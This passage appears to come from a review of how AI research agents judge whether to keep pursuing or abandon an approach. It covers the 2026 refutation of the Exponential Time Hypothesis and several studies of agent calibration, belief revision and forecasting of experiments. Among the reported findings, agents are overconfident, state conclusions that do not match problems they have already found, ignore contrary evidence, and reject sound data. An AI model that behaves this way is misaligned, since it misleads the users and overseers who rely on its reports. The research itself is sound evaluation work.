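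An agent can apply Lakatos's test by writing down a prediction before it tries each fix. For example, if it thinks the detectors fail because long statements blur the signal, it should predict that accuracy falls with length in data it has not yet examined, and that splitting long statements helps. An improvement only on the statements used to design the fix doesn't count as a successful prediction. If the agent tries many fixes, some predictions will also come true by luck. If each of twenty worthless fixes has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Feyerabend also pointed out that a sound idea can go a long time without a confirmed prediction.

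If approaches that rest on different assumptions all stall at the same place, the problem itself may be causing the limit. This is better evidence than ten variants of one design stalling there, but the approaches may have more in common than anyone has noticed. For example, three detectors with different designs could all stall at 62% because they use the same faulty labels.

A proof that a whole class of methods cannot work is stronger evidence, because it also covers attempts that nobody has made. In *Limits on Alternation-Trading Proofs for Time-Space Lower Bounds*, Buss and Williams studied a family of arguments that put a minimum on the time a computer with very little memory needs to solve the satisfiability problem. The best known result was a minimum of about n^c steps, where n is the input size and c = 2cos(π/7), or about 1.80. They proved that no argument in this family can reach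 a higher exponent. An agent using these arguments to seek a higher exponent should change methods at once, but the proof does not rule out a higher minimum.

Sometimes a statement is true even though a known barrier rules out one kind of proof. Complexity theorists ask whether a proof would still work if every computer could consult the same imaginary black box, called an oracle. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a new oracle for which interactive proofs cannot verify everything that a quantum computer can solve efficiently. So no proof that works for all oracles can show that interactive proofs cover all such problems. But researchers have long had a proof that they do, which uses a step that fails for some oracles. An agent that treated the oracle result as settling the problem would have given up on a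 true statement.

### Repeated failure among human researchers

How people fail may be more informative than how often they fail. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tracked repeated attempts using data on 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists for a major type of US health research grant, 58,111 startups with venture capital, and 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organizations. Success meant winning the grant, taking the startup public or selling it at a high price, or killing at least one person in an attack. The study compared those who eventually succeeded after a run of failures with those who had not succeeded and whose last failure was at least five years old.

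The people who later succeeded and those who did not had similar numbers of failures, and their first attempts were of similar quality. But the time between failures shrank as failures accumulated among those who later succeeded, while it showed no clear trend in the other group. The average times already differed by the second failure. A simple model using only the timing of the first three failures predicted which grant applicants would eventually succeed with an AUROC close to 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

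Quality also improved between the first and second attempts in the successful group but not in the unsuccessful one. This evidence is weaker for scientists than for the other two populations, because the p-value for the scientists' improvement was 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant proposal. For each part, a person either reuses the best version from the last k attempts or makes a new one of random quality. If the best earlier version has quality x, on a scale from 0 to 1, they make a new one with probability (1 − x)^α. Improvement continues only if k is greater than 1/α. With α = 0.6, the threshold is about 1.7, so a person who looks back at two attempts keeps improving but would stagnate with only one. Looking back at three gives the same long-run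 rate of improvement as remembering every attempt.

In this model, people who stagnate work no less than others, but they make more changes and lose parts that were already good. The hard pivots that Ma and colleagues observed in AI agents resemble this, because they discard what earlier failures taught. An agent could therefore track whether each new attempt takes less effort and scores better than the last, although a faster pace may only mean that it is repeating itself.

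The study does not show when anyone should quit, because nobody knows what the people in the other group would have achieved if they had carried on. Some might have succeeded on the next attempt. All three goals were also attainable, since others attained them, so a stagnating grant applicant probably needs a better way of revising proposals. A stagnating research agent may instead have a goal that no one can reach.

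Researchers also tend to have less impact when they change direction. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured this effect across millions of papers and patents. They gave each paper a higher score the less the journals it cites overlapped with those its authors had recently cited. Papers with higher scores were less likely to be among the most cited 5% in their field and year. The penalty has grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside events prompted the move, as when researchers turned to COVID-19.

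This does not show that a stuck researcher should stay. Hill and colleagues could measure the impact of published work, but not of what researchers would have produced by continuing with a failing approach, which might have been nothing. The penalty is better understood as one drawback of switching, like the fifteen steps of building tools in the earlier example. It may be smaller for AI agents because a language model has already been trained on much of the literature in the new area, though an agent that switches still loses the code and notes it built up for the old approach.

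### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems disproved computer scientists' decades-old belief that a problem called 3-SAT was inherently hard, a belief based on repeated failure to find a fast algorithm. 3-SAT asks whether some setting of n on/off switches satisfies a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Under ETH, better algorithms could lower the exponent, but not below cn.

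Progress before the refutation fitted this picture. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* gives the record in August 2026 as about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n). Researchers had reduced c but had not removed it. Beame (2024) observed in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that after more than fifty years the best algorithms barely improved on brute force, and called it reasonable to conjecture that this was the problem's true difficulty.

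Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, listed reasons for such beliefs two years before the refutation and published the list afterwards in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He gave two reasons to believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. Many attempts to find such an algorithm had failed, and, more compelling to him, one would make every problem in the large class NP easy as well. For ETH, he had no comparable theorem, only the failed attempts and personal opinion.

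The refutation came from OpenAI and Anthropic, working separately. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's algorithm, as Fortnow describes it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), replaces the cn in the exponent with a constant times

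n log log n / √(log n),

which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Both companies' results have proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of OpenAI's method, which counts the switch settings that satisfy all the rules of a puzzle. In a hard puzzle, the rules connect the switches so tightly that the puzzle can't be split into small independent parts. The algorithm defines a family of puzzles that vary with a number, T. At T = 0 the puzzle is the original, and at certain other values it nearly splits. The count is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can find its value and slopes where the puzzle is easy and use them to calculate the count at T = 0. In their smallest example, with the rules "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3", the count is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the puzzle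 splits into two parts, one with three solutions and one with a single solution, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so the original puzzle has 3 + 2 = 5 solutions.

Researchers spent decades without finding a solution that fits in an ordinary paper. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained 18-page proof about a month later. They already knew that ETH was false and used ChatGPT extensively, so the short proof does not mean that the algorithm was easy to find.

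Several of the signs above would have misled an agent here. Independent approaches had failed at the same place. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, noted that backtracking, local search and the polynomial method all gave the same kind of bound for k-SAT (the version with up to k switches per rule), with an advantage over brute force that shrank in proportion to 1/k. This agreement led researchers to conjecture that no algorithm could do fundamentally better. The conjecture is stronger than ETH, and the new algorithms refute both. There had already been some warning, because Vyas and Williams themselves beat the conjectured limit on an easier version with randomly generated puzzles.

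For 3-SAT, returns to scale would not have helped an agent tell a wrong approach from a hard problem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reports that the type of algorithm Anthropic found cannot gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. No computer could store inputs that large. An agent that had implemented the right algorithm and timed it would have seen no improvement at any size it could test, so only a proof could have distinguished it from a wrong one.

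No proof had ruled out every method, and none could have, since the algorithm exists. But limits on particular methods are still easy to misread as limits on the problem. Dias and Lima prove that one form of OpenAI's algorithm needs at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some positive c, on most random puzzles above a certain density. They call such results "barriers for a method, not for a problem", and explain why this barrier does not apply to two other forms of the algorithm.

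The search also had no positive control, so nobody knew how likely it was to find a faster algorithm if one existed. Suppose a theorist in 1999 thought ETH was as likely to be true as false. If the next 27 years of research had a 90% chance of finding any such algorithm, finding none should have raised the theorist's confidence in ETH to 91%. If the chance was 30%, that confidence should have risen to 59%. Experts looking at the same record could therefore disagree widely about related questions. In a 2018 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow reported that Ryan Williams gave P = NP a 20% chance, and called this nearly 20 points too high.

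Using the failures as evidence was still reasonable. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argued that too much skepticism can harm science, and that ignoring everything short of a proof would not help researchers reach the truth any faster. It is harder to say what the failures were evidence for. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in complexity assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon, "so they do point to the extreme hardness" of certain problems. The forecast held for ten years, but the inference from it to hardness was much less secure, because researchers can fail for decades to find a solution that exists. An agent should therefore report "current methods are unlikely to solve this soon" separately from "this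 cannot be done".

Lakatos's test also applies to the field's response. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on inputs of length L, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are not that fast, so they don't refute the older hypothesis, and many results that relied on ETH still hold under it with slightly weaker bounds. It counts in the hypothesis's favor that nobody invented it to explain away the refutation. But adopting it means retreating to a weaker claim that predicts nothing new, and the main support for it is still that nobody has found a faster algorithm.

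ETH is also only one case, and it became famous because the stall ended. Gasarch recounts that in the same season, AI disproved two similar conjectures about the speed of algorithms but proved the Unique Games Conjecture, another widely used assumption about hardness, so one of Gasarch's four favorite assumptions was right. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that OpenAI's systems solved fewer than 10% of the problems they were given in the large batch released in early October, and that none of those results brought P versus NP closer to a solution. For most of these problems, it is still unknown whether researchers have been using the wrong approach or the problem is simply hard.

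## Do agents lower their confidence when work goes badly?

If an agent is well calibrated, its average confidence across many tasks should stay level as it works, while a gap opens between its estimates for the tasks that will succeed and those that will fail. Suppose an agent will succeed on 40% of a large set of tasks and gives each a 40% chance at the start. Halfway through each task, it revises its estimate, raising it to 70% for half of the tasks and lowering it to 10% for the rest. Its average estimate is still 40%, but if the new estimates are right, it now averages about 63% on the tasks that will succeed and 25% on those that will fail. If the average falls, the early estimates were too high or the later ones are too low.

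### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues looked for this gap in 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, in runs of up to about 15 minutes. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the work, it saw the attempt so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed code change).

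| Average estimate (AUROC in brackets) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
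| Finished patch, bug-finding review | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini solved 22% of the tasks, but its reviewers gave the finished patches an average 77% chance of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

The estimates fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but they fell almost equally whether the attempt succeeded or failed. The averages for successful and failed attempts stayed within five points of each other throughout, compared with nearly forty points in the hypothetical case above. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Claude's estimates fell more on tasks it solved (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). A company that stopped Claude's runs whenever the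 estimate dropped below a threshold would have stopped attempts that were going to succeed about as often as ones that were going to fail.

Gemini is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, so its later estimates ranked the attempts somewhat better than chance, though the AUROC is imprecise because only 22 attempts succeeded. The estimates were still 45 points too high on average at the last check during the work.

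Confidence then rose once the patch was finished, from 17% to 61% for Claude. The final reviewers saw the patch but not the difficulties in producing it. A neat result can hide how badly the work went, so anyone reviewing a research agent's paper should also read its experiment log.

For all three models, estimates made before any work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patches did. None of these differences is statistically significant, but one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, shows how they could arise. Before starting, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because the work depended on an exact setting name it could not look up. The reviewer gave 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

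### Asking for bugs

The bug-finding review differed from the ordinary review only in its instructions. The ordinary prompt asked whether the patch was correct, while the bug-finding prompt told the reviewer to look for edge cases, failures and gaps before giving an estimate. On one task where the patch failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would drop the new information before displaying it, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

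Average estimates fell by 12 to 15 points under the new prompt, and calibration improved for all three models. But lowering every estimate equally would also improve calibration, so the prompt adds information only if it lowers the estimates for bad patches more than the estimates for good ones.

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's confidence estimates almost equally, by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed. Kaddour and colleagues found that applying Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction, to the ordinary estimates worked much better. They compared the methods by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate among forecasts with similar confidence. GPT's ECE was 0.01 with Platt scaling and 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt.

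For the other two models, the prompt probably did add information. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on passing patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Both models' AUROC rose, though neither increase is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The bug-finding review cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

Even these better estimates were less accurate than always stating each model's overall success rate. That constant forecast would have Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the bug-finding reviews scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. It requires knowing the success rate in advance, but a company that keeps records of its agents' past work has a fair idea of it.

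Asking several models did not help much either. On 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but they were right on only 13% of those tasks. Under the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement between models is weak evidence when they share the same optimism.

### Learning from earlier failures

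An agent could also use its record on previous tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models nine coding contracts in a row. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could complete about half of them, which meant accepting them all would earn nothing on average. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it learned the outcome before the next offer.

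Some models became more cautious. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. But every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50% through the ninth contract, even though they had failed half the time.

The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more selective, not by getting much better at telling which contracts they could complete. They had some of this ability from the start but accepted too many contracts to profit from it. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, which suggests that inflated estimates, rather than a taste for risk, caused most of the bad decisions. The models had no hidden reasoning in this experiment, so they could not solve the task before giving a forecast.

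In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten model configurations, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems. The models estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. At first their confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve, which better separated those tasks from the ones they would fail, but confidence on the failing tasks gradually caught up. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

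Claude models therefore gained confidence in one study and lost it in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. The tasks and model versions also differed, so it is unclear why the results diverged. In both studies, working on a task did not reliably help Claude tell which attempts would succeed.

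Later work suggests that agents often don't develop useful doubts until late in a task, when the effort has already been spent. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks estimated their chance of success at 77% on average, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%. The final estimates were much better at identifying failures than the halfway ones, and early predictions were weak under all three ways of asking for them.

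*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) suggests one reason why progress becomes harder to judge later in a task. It tested eight models on embodied tasks (those in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment). Early in a task almost nothing is complete, so an agent that reports no progress is usually right. Later, the agent has to check whether its new actions worked and whether earlier results still hold. The models judged the outcome more accurately after a task than before it, but they also became more confident, and their final expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 9% to 35%. A research agent halfway through a project similarly has some work that is finished and some that only appears to be.

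An agent can have a good AUROC without noticing when its work is going badly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that scores pooled across tasks and steps mix foresight with other factors, such as task difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. An agent that reports 90% at every step of an easy task and 10% at every step of a hard one has an AUROC of 0.9, although it has learned nothing from its work. A better test compares the agent's confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same stage.

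Outside methods can also estimate an agent's chance of success without asking it. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple formula on 48 features of the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words during a run. Compared with stated confidence, the formula reduced ECE from 0.45 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of the improvement on that exam came from correcting the overall level of confidence, as with GPT's bug-finding reviews. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses coding agents' internal activations in a similar way. These methods learn from past runs with known outcomes, which open-ended research rarely provides.

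### Confidence in scientific work

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four short tasks in astronomy and genomics. For each task, the agent could find and run a published specialist model, such as one that estimates a galaxy's redshift (a guide to its distance) from images. The main runs used three sizes of Qwen3.5, and further runs used Step-3.7-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Some instructions required the agent to state the score it expected.

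The researchers divided the difference between expected and actual scores by the gap between the specialist's score and the language model's score alone. On the three tasks where the specialist was better, the middle-sized Qwen model overestimated its result by 0.09 on this scale and Step-3.7-Flash by 0.07. These figures are smaller than the coding results but not directly comparable, because they measure errors in a predicted score rather than in a probability of success. The smallest Qwen model was the most overconfident, and all the Qwen models were better calibrated when they had a full recipe for the task.

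Telling agents to check their work had little effect. Even when the instructions forbade submitting without a convincing check, only 22% of runs compared their answers with reference data, up from 19% with no such instruction. About three quarters checked only the format. Wiedmann and colleagues then gave two of the models a tool that scored answers against the true solution. The average overestimate fell to 0.002 for Qwen and 0.03 for Step-3.7-Flash, and scores improved. Real research has no such tool, but test cases the agent did not use during development can partly replace it.

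Accurate feedback did not always lead agents to change their approach. On a set of astronomy questions, the specialist model scored 67%, while the Qwen models averaged 97% on their own. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs anyway. With the scoring tool, the middle-sized Qwen model no longer overestimated its results, but it still did not try answering the questions itself, and its accuracy rose only from 71% to 73%.

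Giving agents more time sometimes made their results worse. When agents on the redshift task had no information about which specialist to use, raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered their average R² from −0.43 to −0.71. (An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents spent the extra time continuing with a wrong approach. Extra time helped when agents knew how to run the right specialist.

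*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco et al., 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 203 life-science tasks. Some of the analysis tasks contained a planted problem, such as a software setting that runs without errors but gives a misleading result. Graders scored whether the agent spotted the problem and, separately, whether its conclusion reflected how reliable the analysis was.

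Agents fully recognized the problem in 425 evaluations, but in 126 of these (30%) they received only half credit for the conclusion. The share ranged from 19% for Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For example, an agent might write in its log that twenty false statements are too few to test a detector, but still report that the detector does not work.

Agents also doubted sound data. Huang and colleagues gave each of eight models eight datasets with no planted defect, and the models correctly accepted the data in only 19 of the 64 cases. Opus 5 accepted five of its eight, and Astra accepted one. An agent that wrongly rejects sound data may discard evidence that it should change its approach.

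The models also reacted differently to evidence that contradicted their stated expectations. Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis in 92% of such cases, while Astra always declined to propose one. Astra often gave good reasons, but because it declined every time, the results do not show that it can tell when the evidence is good enough. Similarly, agents in the coding study doubted good and bad attempts alike.

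An agent can also misjudge a plan before carrying it out. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies plans that cannot reach the goal even though every step works. For example, a search agent might keep running valid searches that could never return the evidence it needs. No step produces an error message, so the agent sees no sign that it should stop.

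Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by dividing the work among three agents with different memories. The planner's memory contains failed steps, the second agent's contains successful ones, and the third's contains everything. Each agent rates nine candidate plans and predicts how the others would rate them. The paper describes this as choosing plans whose ratings hold up across different information, but its formula favors plans that agents rate higher than they predict the others will. When the system's choice differs from the planner's preferred plan, the system stores a warning for later rounds.

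With Qwen3-Coder-30B, this method raised average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks from 36.5% to 46.3%. Accuracy was 39.4% when agents retried the current step and 41.6% when they went back to an earlier step, which fits the idea that some failures begin before the step where they become visible. The stored warnings seem essential, because without them the new way of choosing plans lowered accuracy on two of the four benchmarks tested. These results are indirect evidence about confidence, because more correct answers suggest better plans but do not show how often the agents had misjudged feasibility or whether their ratings became better calibrated.

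### Do agents revise their beliefs?

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how agents handle evidence as they work. They ran agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight areas, including molecular simulation, identifying unknown ions and working out hidden electrical circuits. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the analysis of reasoning covered 619 of these tasks.

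Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps in each record as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments. It linked related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted, and quoted the text behind each label. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. In a sample of 25 records, human experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels and with Claude on 95.7%.

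| Pattern in an agent's record | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Never updates a belief | 71% |
| Collects a result and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| States a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| Revises a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Tests one hypothesis with several independent kinds of evidence | 7% |

Both figures are shares of whole records, not of individual results or refutations. A record counts toward the 68% if the agent left even one result unused. The 26% is a share of all records, including those where the agent's first hypothesis was correct and it had no refutation to respond to. An unused result is not always a mistake. The pattern was more common in routine workflows (82%), where agents performed best, than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). Still, in many hypothesis-driven tasks the agents had rival explanations to rule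 out and rarely gathered the evidence to do so.

The agents learned little from failed attempts. When Ríos-García and colleagues started some runs with part of the record of an earlier failure, success rates on workflow tasks stayed almost the same. The choice between two scaffolds accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability, but the scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent expressed its actions. Wiedmann and colleagues changed behavior much more by adding a tool that returned new evidence.

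Labeling a written record can miss a change in belief that the agent didn't mention. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the evidence and comparing the answers. It ran agents on three versions of each biological question. One shuffled and renamed the data but kept the evidence intact, another removed the evidence for the correct answer, and the third reversed that evidence.

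Shuffling changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, and answers agreed 98% of the time in both cases. When the researchers removed the evidence, answers from agents using Claude still earned 77% of the credit under the original answer key. The agents often noticed that the evidence was missing but gave the answer anyway. Even reversing the evidence often left the answer unchanged. These tests show a failure to update more convincingly than the labeled records do, because the researchers knew exactly what had changed.

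Requiring agents to write down their beliefs makes such failures easier to find. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent with ordinary planning moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to new hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and revising it. Under the paper's Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent assigns each hypothesis a probability and links every later change to specific evidence. A reader can then see whether a failed test changed the agent's beliefs, although the probabilities may still be wrong.

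### From coding to research

Agents are overconfident in coding, embodied tasks and scientific analysis, so research agents probably are too, but the degree of overconfidence is much less likely to be the same. Kaddour and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for scientific work, which often has no clear measure of success. Coding benchmarks and FIRE-Bench also use problems that someone has already solved, so they cannot show whether an agent recognizes a goal that is out of reach.

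The tests also measure different kinds of confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence that a claim is true from its judgment of its own competence. The coding studies mostly measure judgments of competence, while DISCERN's conclusion scores measure confidence in claims. A research agent needs both kinds because it has to judge whether it could make an approach work and whether its failures so far show that the approach is wrong. Forecasting how an experiment will turn out is a further skill.

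Good judgment in one field may not predict good judgment in a neighboring one. Huang and colleagues ranked their models in each of eight areas of life science and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.95 for how much text the models processed during analysis, but 0.57 for how well their conclusions matched the evidence and 0.15 for accepting sound data. Astra never proposed a hypothesis from surprising evidence in the life-science tasks, but it did follow such evidence in a separate set of nuclear-decay tasks. A company should therefore test an agent's judgment on problems like those the agent will work on.

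The evidence on recent models is also incomplete. Kaddour and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2026, and Barkan and colleagues tested still older ones. DISCERN includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but it grades their findings and does not collect estimates of their chance of success as they work, so it cannot show whether newer models have overcome cold feet. The coding and specialist-model runs lasted at most about 20 minutes, while a stalled research project can go on for days. None of these studies had an agent judge a whole field.

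## Can agents tell in advance which research will succeed?

An agent with sixteen ideas and enough compute for three has to guess which three to run. Its forecast also determines how much it should learn from a failure, because an unexpected failure is a stronger reason to suspect the setup or the approach. Agents are overconfident when they forecast their own success at a task. Forecasting an experiment is different because someone else may carry it out. Most tests of this skill use machine learning experiments, which researchers can run to check the forecasts.

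### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had models read descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from conference papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 pairs from earlier papers and gave it a tool that finds and summarizes related work. The resulting system was right on 77% of the test pairs.

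Human experts found the task hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) to judge 45 of the pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance, while the system was right 64.4% of the time. Counting only the best judge on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but this overstates the experts' ability because the best judges were chosen by their results on the same 45 pairs. The system got only seven more pairs right than the majority and two more than the best judges, so the test is better evidence that experts struggle with the task than that the system beats them.

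Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. But they asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. Guessing at random each time would therefore score 25%. A model that always picked the longer description could score 50%, even if length were unrelated to which ideas work.

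A more realistic test used 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, so even a modest ability to predict the results would save a lot of work. The system predicted 21 of the 33 results correctly (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Much smaller models can learn the same skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs from public leaderboards. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. On subjects outside NLP, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, the trained model's accuracy dropped to 46%, the same as GPT-5's. A version trained to reason before answering reached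 49% on those subjects. It reached 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, whose own system had scored 77% on them. An agent that forecasts well in one field may therefore do much worse in another.

A model's reasons for its forecast may not help much either. Mule and colleagues found that this same version often wrote superficial justifications, such as saying that one idea was more recent even though the descriptions contained no dates.

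An agent can also correctly predict which of two ideas will do better without knowing whether either is good enough. Suppose it correctly predicts that one detector of false statements will beat another, and the two turn out to catch 55% and 40% of false statements. Both are worse than the existing tool, which catches 60%. The agent has to predict the percentage each detector will catch to know in advance that both will fall short.

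### Predicting the size of an effect

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight past machine-learning competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. For example, averaging two models' predictions cut one solution's error from 0.432 to 0.361. Five language models then predicted each new score from the task, the current code and score, the idea and the code change. After excluding failed runs and unusable predictions, Bansal and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores for 269 changes.

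| Forecaster | R² | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

R² here measures how closely the forecasts and results follow a straight line. It also indicates how useful the forecasts are for choosing among many ideas. Under a simple statistical model, the idea a forecaster ranks first achieves, on average, √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49, so its top-ranked idea would achieve 70% of that gain on average.

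Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When an idea raised the score by two standard deviations, for instance, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted a rise of about 1.2. But any forecaster with incomplete information should do this, because it can't tell beforehand which ideas will have extreme results. An agent planning its work needs to know how much change to expect when it forecasts a large one. This is given by the slope of actual change against predicted change, which equals R² divided by the slope of predicted change against actual change. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, so its predicted changes were about a quarter too large on average. Kimi K3's were about 60% too large.

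Forecast accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Astra's R² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favored their own ideas. An agent's real list of candidates may be harder to rank than the list tested here, though, because it contains only ideas the agent considers promising.

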